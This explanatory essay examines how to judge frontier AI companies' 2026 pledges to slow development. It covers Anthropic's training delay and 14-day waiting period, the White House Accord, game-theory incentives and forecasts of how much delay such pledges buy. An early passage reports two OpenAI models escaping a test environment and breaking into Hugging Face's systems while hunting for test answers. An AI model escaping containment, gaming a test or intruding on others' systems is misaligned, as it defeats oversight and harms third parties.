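# How to judge AI companies' promises to slow down: stated commitments, incentives and conduct

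## What AI companies have said about slowing down, and why it is hard to judge

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, work on scientific problems and carry out long tasks for a user. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, compete with them. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies began saying publicly that AI development should slow down. During the same months, Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models and prepared to sell shares to the public.

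In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. Amodei wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The other is an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the open internet through an unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the models were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable group of models with equally misaligned aims could do catastrophic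 harm.

### Why restraint costs a company something

AI companies develop frontier models in generations. They train each model on a very large number of specialised chips, refine and test it, use it internally and sell access to it. Customers tend to pay for the strongest model available, and companies use that revenue to buy the chips and hire the staff they need for the next generation. A company that reaches a new generation first therefore has more money to spend on staying ahead.

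AI companies also use their models to help build the next ones, so the company with the strongest model has the best tool for making its successor. Anthropic said in June that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, according to Reuters (2026). Voluntary restraint, meaning holding back from training, using or releasing a model when no law requires it, gives up some of this advantage and some revenue. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay takes up nearly half of that lead.

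Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose between slowing and racing, and both would rather slow together than race together. The numbers rank each company's outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Company B slows | Company B races |
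|---|---|---|
| Company A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows, A does better by racing (4 against 3). If B races, A again does better by racing (2 against 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and each ends up with 2, although each could have had 3 if both had slowed. In its June paper, Anthropic concluded that a pause by a single company would be easier to carry out but would mainly change who leads. Experts who spoke to Nolan in July made a similar point, saying that the companies want government-backed rules that bind everyone at once and allow someone to verify that a slowdown is happening.

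The model leaves out a good deal, including that real companies face the choice repeatedly and can attract staff and customers by means other than speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that careful practices attract recruits and that rivals then copy those practices to compete, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He also concedes that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A safety-minded company that accepts the argument therefore has a reason to restrain itself but also a reason to stay in front, which means continuing to build.

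The ranking in the table is also an assumption. A company that is well ahead might prefer racing over any joint slowdown, or it might strongly favor a joint slowdown that would freeze its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race, and Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This doesn't make the proposal a bad one, but an outsider cannot assume that every company would lose equally from restraint, or that the leader would lose anything from joint restraint.

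### What "slowing down" can mean

The companies now favour the word "pacing", which means slowing improvements in AI capabilities without stopping development. People who agree on the word can have very different measures in mind.

A company can pause training. Anthropic said on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long early stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how well it follows its users' intentions and human values) and to protect its weights, the learned settings that a thief would need to copy. A pause can also be partial. OpenAI paused some of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). While a training run waits, researchers can keep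 experimenting and improving existing models, so a pause may delay development by less time than it lasts.

A cap on the computing power used for research would take effect earlier, before a company commits to a large training run. At that stage, its researchers test methods on smaller models, and with fewer chips they could run fewer experiments. The cap would still limit research if AI models took over the researchers' work, since an experiment needs the same computing power whoever designs it.

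A waiting period is a set time during which a company may not use a new model for research on making later models more capable. It does not in itself stop the company from using the new model for other work. The restriction is aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, and that Anthropic will try out a 14-day wait.

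The fourth measure, delaying a release, is the one the public notices most, but it does not necessarily slow development. A company might finish a model in January, plan to sell it from March, and then hold it back until June. Customers would wait three months longer, but the company's engineers could use the model from January and, with its help, may still have the next one ready on the original date. Using a model in a company's own work is called internal deployment, and a release delay does not restrict it. The delay does have indirect effects, since the company earns less in the meantime and rivals have no new product to study or respond to. But a report that a company has "held back" a model is not enough to show whether anything has slowed down.

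Reports often fail to distinguish between delaying a model's release and delaying its training. The headline of Nolan's November article referred to a pause on the "release" of Anthropic's next model, but the article described a delay in training, which is a stronger measure.

### The statements of 2026

- Early June: Anthropic and OpenAI publish papers warning about the speed of AI progress.
- 28 July: More than 1,200 AI company employees publish a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".
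- 12 September: Amodei calls for a slowdown, and the heads of rival companies agree.
- 29 September: Company leaders and President Trump sign the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement.
- 26 October: Anthropic publishes its S-1, the registration document for selling shares to the public.
- 30 November: Amodei's second essay reports a training delay and proposes legislation.

The companies' conduct contrasted with these statements from the start, which makes the statements hard to judge. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) points out that in the same two weeks as the June papers, both companies also released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially for a stock market listing.

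The July signatories, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down later. They did not ask any company to slow down then. By September the request had become more urgent. Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in social media posts, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026).

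Amodei and Musk signed the accord that followed seventeen days later, as did the heads of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. They undertook to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor test them and have a board committee review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". These steps could help outsiders find out what a company is doing, but they set no limit on how fast it may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

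The November essay, published less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, is the only item on the list in which a company reported holding back a training run voluntarily.

### Words, conduct and what each can show

A stated commitment is a company's public promise to do or not do a specific thing. Revealed intent is what we can infer about a company's aims from its choices when they require it to give something up. The second term adapts an idea from the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 studying consumers through what they buy, without relying on what they say they want. A shopper who could afford either tea or coffee and buys tea has revealed a preference for tea. This inference depends on the shopper having had a choice, so buying tea when the shop has run out of coffee is not evidence of a preference.

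The same condition limits what anyone can learn from a company's conduct, because conduct reflects constraints as well as aims. A company that trains fewer models than it planned may have become more cautious, or it may be short of chips. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-5.6 model because US officials had raised concerns about what the model could do, so the delay is better evidence of the government's intentions than of OpenAI's. Conversely, a company that keeps racing may sincerely want to slow down but see no way to do so alone.

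Anthropic's training delay is hard to judge from outside. Amodei says that the company chose it freely and that no security incident prompted it. Before treating the delay as evidence of the company's intent, an outsider would want to know whether the chips, data and staff were ready on the original date. Amodei also says that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others. This is a real sacrifice if those people would otherwise have been building the next model, but less of one if the company was waiting for chips and had staff to spare.

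The distinction between cheap talk and costly signals helps in judging what companies say. Cheap talk is a statement the speaker gives up nothing to make, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act or promise that would hurt an insincere speaker more than a sincere one, so it is evidence of sincerity. A social media post agreeing that AI should slow down is close to pure cheap talk. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Admitting them could be a costly signal, because a company that meant to break its promises would have more to fear from them.

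The 2026 statements are hard to judge because a sincere company caught in the prisoner's dilemma would warn about the danger, ask for rules that bind everyone, and keep building until the rules arrived, and an insincere company could do the same. Warnings draw attention to the power of its products, and asking for common rules commits it to nothing in the meantime. The combination Stan described in June, warnings alongside new models and share listings, therefore fits both. Market reactions do not settle the matter either. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when trading opened after the delay became public, so investors apparently did not see the delay as a serious loss, though rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking were circulating at the same time.

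An outsider who wants to get further can put these questions to any such statement, in this order:

1. Is it a commitment at all, or is it a hope, a forecast or a request to someone else?
2. If the company kept its word, how much would development slow?
3. What would make the promise believable, and would an insincere company have found it expensive to make?
4. How do investors and a stock-market listing change what the company gains or loses by keeping it?
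5. Who could hold the company to it?
6. How have AI companies kept their earlier pledges?
7. How often have voluntary pledges worked in other industries?
8. What is the company doing now, and how can someone outside it check?

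## How to tell a commitment from a hope, a forecast or a request

A company makes a commitment when it says it will do something, so others can later check whether it did. Hopes, forecasts and requests may use almost the same words. If a company writes "we hope to wait 60 days before using a new model", it can skip the wait without breaking its word. "We expect the industry to slow down next year" is a forecast, which may turn out wrong. "Every company should wait 60 days" is a request, and it commits the company only if the company adds that it will wait too.

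Public statements about slowing down often mix commitments, hopes, forecasts and requests, sometimes within a paragraph. Verbs are a useful clue, since "will" and "commit" usually introduce a promise while "hope", "could" and "should" usually do not, but they can mislead. Amodei's statement in September that "we must slow the pace" of improving AI models sounded like a resolution, but "we" could mean Anthropic, the AI industry or society as a whole. A more reliable method is to return to the original text and try to fill in seven fields.

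### The seven fields

The table below fills in these fields for an invented company that promises to wait before using new models in its research. For each field, the last column gives something the company could do if that field were left blank and still claim to have kept its promise.

| Field | A complete promise | What an empty field would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Company A and its subsidiaries | Moving the work to a subsidiary |
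| To what act? | It will not use a newly trained frontier model in research on later models | Slowing something unimportant |
| From when? | From 1 March 2027 | Putting off the start |
| Under what condition? | Whatever competitors do | Explaining later that it had expected rivals to join |
| Until when? | For 60 days after each model's training ends, at least until March 2029 | Waiting a day, or waiting for one model only |
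| On what evidence? | An outside evaluator checks the computing records and reports every three months | Breaking the promise unnoticed |
| With what way out? | Only to repair a serious security flaw, with a public notice within a week | Making an exception whenever the wait became expensive |

A promise that names no action can't be checked. A missing end date matters more in a promise to wait than in a promise to adopt a lasting practice, because the length of the wait is most of what the company is promising. Exceptions can be reasonable, since emergencies happen. If a company has described its exceptions in advance, it has to use them openly. A company that allowed for none will be tempted to reinterpret the promise.

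To judge whether a company has kept a conditional promise, outsiders need evidence of whether the condition was met as well as what the company did. OpenAI has promised to stop development if it reaches "critical", the highest tier of risk in its safety policies, and to resume only with stronger controls in place. Nolan reported in July that several outside safety experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that tier, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. People outside the company could not establish whether the condition had been met, so they could not tell whether OpenAI had to pause under its promise.

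Amodei's November essay contains a promise that is even harder to test. He wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a firm promise to do something drastic, but it applies only if people inside Anthropic change their minds, so the company could carry on for years without anyone being able to show that it had broken its word.

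### Amodei's September essay

The September essay sets out a three-step plan, and only one step is a promise by Anthropic. In that step, the company would give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Amodei wrote that "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now". Most of the seven fields can be filled in for this promise. It binds Anthropic, takes effect at once, does not depend on rivals and has no end date. It also produces evidence of whether Anthropic is keeping it, because the evaluators' role includes reporting incidents and checking whether the company follows its own safety practices.

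Anthropic has since acted on it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Amodei reported in November that work with embedded evaluators had begun. Access for evaluators does not slow anything down by itself, but it would help outsiders verify a slowdown if a company promised one.

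Amodei calls the next step "democratic coordination". Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He warns that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. His outline of the step includes no figure for the limits and no action Anthropic would take once its rivals agreed, so it is a request to the industry and to governments, not yet a conditional commitment. For the remaining step, global coordination, he asks democratic governments to try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic cannot bring that about, and Amodei does not suggest it could.

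Since pacing does not mean halting model training, a company could support the whole plan and go on training models without a break.

### Amodei's November essay

Amodei's second essay has a part addressed to lawmakers and a part about Anthropic's own conduct. The difference matters because similar measures appear in both.

He described the part for lawmakers as "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". It has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a rule that capabilities may not pass certain thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. Under this outline, the government could block internal training as well as commercial releases that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The speed limit would be a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency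 could lengthen substantially. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reproduces much of the outline's wording.

These are requests, and they bind nobody until a legislature passes them, but outsiders can still compare them with the company's later lobbying. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor that states can build on, and that compliance with it should not shield AI companies from liability. If Anthropic's lobbyists later worked for a weaker bill, the company would not have broken a promise, but it would have contradicted its chief executive.

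Anthropic adopts a 14-day waiting period for itself. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that Anthropic may use the model for safety and security work from the start. It is clear who is bound, to what and for how long. It is less clear which models are covered, because someone has to decide which ones advance the frontier. If a company improves a model in many small steps, that decision could determine whether the wait applies often or hardly at all. Lifland, who projects that the 14-day wait would delay major milestones by some weeks, considered it generous to assume that the longer statutory wait would cover every incremental improvement.

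The largest gap is how long the practice itself will last. Lotz called the waiting period "experimental", Lifland described Anthropic as adopting it "as an experiment", and Parekh reported that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments and not permanent commitments. Amodei introduced them as "steps which we hope to formalize over time" and has also said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The words "hope" and "may" leave the company free to do neither. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) says that Anthropic "has committed" to the same measure. That is accurate but incomplete, because Anthropic could apply the wait to one model, judge the experiment a failure and drop it without going back on what Amodei said.

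The training delay is partly a promise and partly a report of something Anthropic had already done. Anthropic decided that it needed "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training its next generation of models, so it delayed pretraining by "at least six weeks, from November to January" (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei said the company would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

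So the text specifies an act, a start and an earliest end, and the delay does not depend on what rivals do. But the condition for resuming is that Anthropic is satisfied, so the company sets the standard, measures its own progress and announces the result. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the company delayed anything, because they did not have the original schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that announcing a fake pause so publicly would invite someone inside the company to expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle the matter if they saw the earlier plans and published what they found.

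Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Parekh, this pause will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests. This pause, too, has a condition for ending it, and Anthropic decides when it has met that condition.

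### OpenAI's proposals

On the day of Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published one of their own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Earlier that month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a more detailed suggestion, which Kaplan (2026) summarises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. AI companies could each adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to predict text. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone.

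Pachocki's idea would make a good promise if a company adopted it, because it has an act, a condition and a quantity the company can measure. Someone would still have to choose the limits and define the milestones. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's loss data and offering to work on shared measures, but also described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Neither man announced that his company had accepted a limit.

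### The staff statement and the White House Accord

The July statement "Pacing the Frontier" does not commit its many signatories to anything. They declared that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked only the US government to act. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party, but did not want a pause.

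*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the signatory list captured on the day of publication. It has 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267, are anonymous. The named ones include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, a recruiter and an account executive. The statement is good evidence of concern among the people who build these models, but none of the signatures commits an employer.

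Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists internal audits in addition to the internal controls, outside audits and board reviews described earlier, making four layers of oversight.

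The Accord therefore binds named companies to fairly definite acts, and outside audits could provide evidence of whether they comply. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules, although the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation. The Accord also does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not contradict himself when he signed it seventeen days after dissenting, by Parekh's account, from Amodei's call for a slowdown.

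For Google, Meta and xAI, the Accord is the firmest of the 2026 texts discussed here. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and spoke of the need to build public confidence. Hassabis and Musk had endorsed Amodei's September essay, but most of its plan depends on joint action, so an outsider cannot infer from their endorsements what Google DeepMind or xAI would do alone.

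### The statements compared

| Statement | Whom it binds, and to what | From when and until when | Condition | Evidence and way out | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September: embedded evaluators | Anthropic, to give outsiders employee-like access | From September 2026, ongoing | None | Evaluators' reports; Anthropic could withdraw access | Unilateral commitment, but not to slow down |
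| Amodei, September: limits on the rate of progress | Nobody yet | Open | Companies agree and governments help | Open | Request |
| Amodei, November: waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Frontier companies, if a law passes | Open | Lawmakers act | An agency could lengthen the wait | Request to lawmakers |
| Amodei, November: 14-day wait | Anthropic, not to use a new model in capability research | 14 days after training each model | The model "advances the frontier" | Evaluators could check; Anthropic may end the experiment | Unilateral commitment, on trial |
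| Amodei, November: training delay | Anthropic, not to start pretraining its next model | November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest | Anthropic must be satisfied before it resumes | Evaluators could check; Anthropic judges its own progress | Unilateral act, with a promise to extend it if necessary |
| Amodei, November: release pause | Anthropic, not to release new frontier models generally | Until misuse filters improve | None concerning rivals | The public can see releases; Anthropic judges the filters | Unilateral act that need not slow development |
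| Pachocki, November: common limits | Nobody yet | Until monitoring reaches a milestone | Each company adopts the limits | Pretraining loss and other measurements | Proposal |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nobody; it asks the US government to support new tools | Open | None | Does not apply | Request |
| White House Accord, September | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, to controls and audits | Signed 29 September 2026 | None concerning rivals | Outside auditors and boards; no legal force | Voluntary joint commitment, but not to slow down |

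Only two rows, the 14-day wait and the training delay, record a company binding itself to slow some part of its own development. Both commitments are from Anthropic and date from November, and Anthropic decides when each restraint ends.

### Common misreadings

News reports have to shorten these texts, and they usually cut the qualifications first. The AI Daily Brief ran an item about the July statement under the headline *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The signatories had asked for help in building the means to slow down, so that they would have the option, but they had not asked to be slowed down. The misreading makes the industry seem more willing to stop than it was, and when companies later carry on as before, it makes the industry seem to have broken a promise.

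A related mistake is to read a signature as company policy. Hundreds of OpenAI staff call for pacing, but it does not follow that OpenAI does. Amodei's signature is a harder case because, as chief executive, he has the authority to direct Anthropic's policy. Even so, his signature cannot commit Anthropic to more than the text contains, and the text contains no request to the company.

Writers also leave out conditions such as "if others do". Reporting Pachocki's suggestion as an agreement by OpenAI to cap its models' abilities would turn a proposal for several companies into a promise by one. A summary of the September plan makes the same mistake if it says Amodei was "committing" to limits on progress. He used that word about evaluators and left the limits to joint action. Readers can check for this error by searching the original text for "if", "once", "provided" and "together", and seeing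 whether the summary keeps those words.

As described earlier, a delayed release can be confused with delayed training, and this was especially easy in November because Anthropic had paused both. The summary that accompanied Johnson's article described a six-week delay to a model's release, but the six weeks applied to pretraining. Constantin's (2026) headline, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, could lead readers to expect a finished model in January, but January is the earliest its training would begin. Readers can avoid this confusion by filling in the "act" field from the essay itself.

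### Why an honest promise may be conditional

A promise to slow down "if others do" is sometimes an excuse, but it can also be honest. A company can honestly promise only what it is able and willing to do. If its leaders believe that slowing alone would let a less careful rival take the lead, a conditional promise is more honest than an unconditional one.

RogerDearnaley, who also commented on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated this reasoning with numbers. Suppose a company thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent if it stays in the race and 60 per cent if it drops out while others carry on. By its own estimate, stopping alone would lower that chance by 20 percentage points, even though it regards the remaining risk as terrible and would welcome a joint slowdown.

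The arithmetic assumes that the company really is safer than its rivals, which every company in the race can believe about itself, and that stopping would not influence anyone else. Suppose that a joint halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent, and that the company's example would lead the others to stop with probability *p*. Stopping alone is then the better choice if 0.95*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*) is greater than 0.80, that is, if *p* is above about 57 per cent. Amodei argues that rivals tend to copy Anthropic's responsible practices. The more weight he gives to that argument, the less he can rely on the claim that restraint by one company achieves nothing, although a rival gives up far less by copying a hiring or testing practice than by copying a halt.

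A conditional promise can also give a competitor a reason to slow down, which an unconditional one cannot. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, company B gets 4 if it races while A slows, and 3 if both slow. If A promises to slow for exactly as long as B does, then A will race whenever B races, and B will get only 2. B therefore does better by slowing. If A's promise were unconditional, B could race and get 4. A conditional promise works only if A can quickly see what B is doing and B believes that A will respond. If B could race in secret for six months, it would gain an advantage before A responded.

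The wording also has to avoid a deadlock. If two companies each promise to slow down only after the other has, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. They can avoid this by agreeing on a common start date or on an event that triggers everyone's obligations at once. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, uses test results as the trigger. When a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers receive notice and pause related work, and they all resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. One version is entirely voluntary and relies on public pressure.

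A useful conditional promise names the event that triggers it, who decides whether that event has happened, and what the company will then do. "We will adopt a 60-day wait within a month of OpenAI and Google doing the same, and METR will confirm the dates" would meet that standard. "We would support a coordinated slowdown" falls short because the company could refuse every specific proposal and still say it supported the idea.

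## How much a pledge would slow development if it were kept

A pledge slows development by the gap between the date on which the company reaches some capability under the pledge and the date on which it would have done so otherwise. The length of a pause is a poor guide to that gap. If a company delays a training run that would have had to wait for chips anyway, it gives up nothing. If its researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, the run starts later but produces a better model. A company can therefore keep its promise fully and still reach the next level of capability on almost the same date. Outsiders can only estimate the gap, because nobody can observe when the company would have reached that capability without the pledge.

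### Estimating the delay step by step

Suppose Company A promises not to start pretraining for 60 days. How much this delays training depends on when the company would otherwise have started. If its new data centre needed another 20 days of work before training could begin, the pledge delays training by only 40 days.

How much a pledge would slow development also depends on which activities it covers. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) distinguishes a pause in frontier training runs from one that also stops small-scale capabilities research. Company A has promised only to pause frontier training runs, so its researchers can continue their small-scale experiments.

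Some pledges would not slow a company down even if it kept them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Giving safety research more computing power delayed new capabilities only when it came from capability research, not when it came from customers. A promise to give safety researchers a fifth of the chips is therefore not a promise to slow down unless the company also commits to taking them from capability research. The promise may still be worth having without that commitment, because in one of Gan's cases taking the chips from customers cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered it by at most about one more percentage point.

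The third step is to ask how much progress depends on the activity. Say Company A's models improve 40 per cent more slowly without new pretraining, because the rest of their improvement comes from better methods and from later stages of training. Over 40 days, the company loses 16 days of progress. Finally, some of the work moves elsewhere. If the company turns its idle chips and staff to experiments that recover half the loss, 8 days of delay remain. As a formula:

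delay = (T − T₀) × d × (1 − m)

Here T is the promised pause, T₀ is the part that would have happened anyway, d is the share of progress that depends on the activity, and m is the share of the loss that the company makes up through other work. These numbers are only illustrative, but none is extreme, and with them a promised 60-day pause delays development by 8 days.

The formula treats progress as steady, but a delay can grow if each late model delays the next one, or shrink if the company catches up afterwards. Researchers call the potential for a sudden catch-up an "overhang". According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training leads to faster progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if developers can then return to roughly where they would have been without it.

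Work can also move to competitors. If Company A leads by three months and delays by five, the world gets the new capability only three months later, because a rival reaches it first. The rival may slow down too if it depends on the leader. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that restraint in the United States would probably slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power, which a modest slowdown would not remove. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a slowdown lasting years would outlast it.

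### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, has put the November pledges through its own forecasting model. The model represents how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it, a period the group calls "takeoff". Lifland published the results the day after Amodei's essay, using two milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is as good at AI research as the best humans and fully automates it. At that point, a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all the human ones than have the world's best human team without AI.
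- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can automate nearly all white-collar work.

Gould and Bostock used the same forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
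| 60 to 90 day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

For the six-week delay to a single pretraining run, Lifland gives one figure: "dangerous capabilities" arrive 2 to 3 days later.

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is only experimental and is narrower than the one in the table, so it might slow development by two to four weeks only if Anthropic made it comprehensive and kept to it.

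A waiting period achieves little because, as Gould and Bostock explain, the company continues its research with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The total delay can still grow longer than the waiting period, because researchers also have to wait to use each delayed improvement in their work.

In a simplified calculation, a wait slows progress more when progress is already fast. Suppose AI does all the research, and capability *C* rises at a rate proportional to the capability of the model doing the work. Without a wait, d*C*/d*t* = *kC*(*t*). With a wait of length *L*, the model doing the work is always *L* out of date, so d*C*/d*t* = *kC*(*t* − *L*), and capability grows at a rate *g* that satisfies *g* = *k*e^(−*gL*). If capability would otherwise have doubled every six months, a two-month wait stretches the doubling time to about 7.3 months, an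 increase of about a fifth. If it would have doubled every two months, the same wait stretches the doubling time to about 3.1 months, an increase of more than half, because a two-month-old model is further behind when progress is fast. The AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed, but this calculation gives one reason a wait that does little today could matter more later.

### Why six weeks can become three days

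A delay of 2 to 3 days is about 5 to 7 per cent of the six-week pause in pretraining. Research continues during the pause, with help from existing models. When the run begins in January, the company can use everything it has learned since November, so the resulting model may be better than the one originally planned.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, found the same weakness in Pachocki's suggestion of a common limit based on pretraining loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for a company to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher through later training alone. Unused improvements in method would also accumulate under the limit, so a company that later broke it could catch up very quickly. They still support the idea, because the time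 gained before any catch-up could be worth more than the time lost during it.

Lifland believes the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Even a delay several times longer than estimated would hardly be "very substantial", as Amodei described it, but he was comparing the six weeks with the gaps between rival companies. Anthropic may have to sell an older model for six more weeks, which is expensive, although its research is delayed by only days. The estimate also leaves out whatever the company gains in security and alignment during the pause.

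### How much confidence the estimates deserve

The forecasting model has changed a lot in a year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous version had. It based that date on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses" because it was unclear what task length, if any, would amount to full automation. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers.

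By November the forecasts had moved the other way. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

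Not all errors of this kind carry over into the estimates of delay. Each delay is the difference between two runs of the same forecasting model, one with the pledge and one without, so a mistake that moves both dates by a year may hardly change the gap. A mistake about how much AI speeds up research is more serious, because that speedup determines how much a company is slowed by using an older AI model. If AI speeds up research only a little, a waiting period causes little delay. METR's wide range is therefore a reason to treat "about 2 weeks" as a rough estimate.

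### Other estimates

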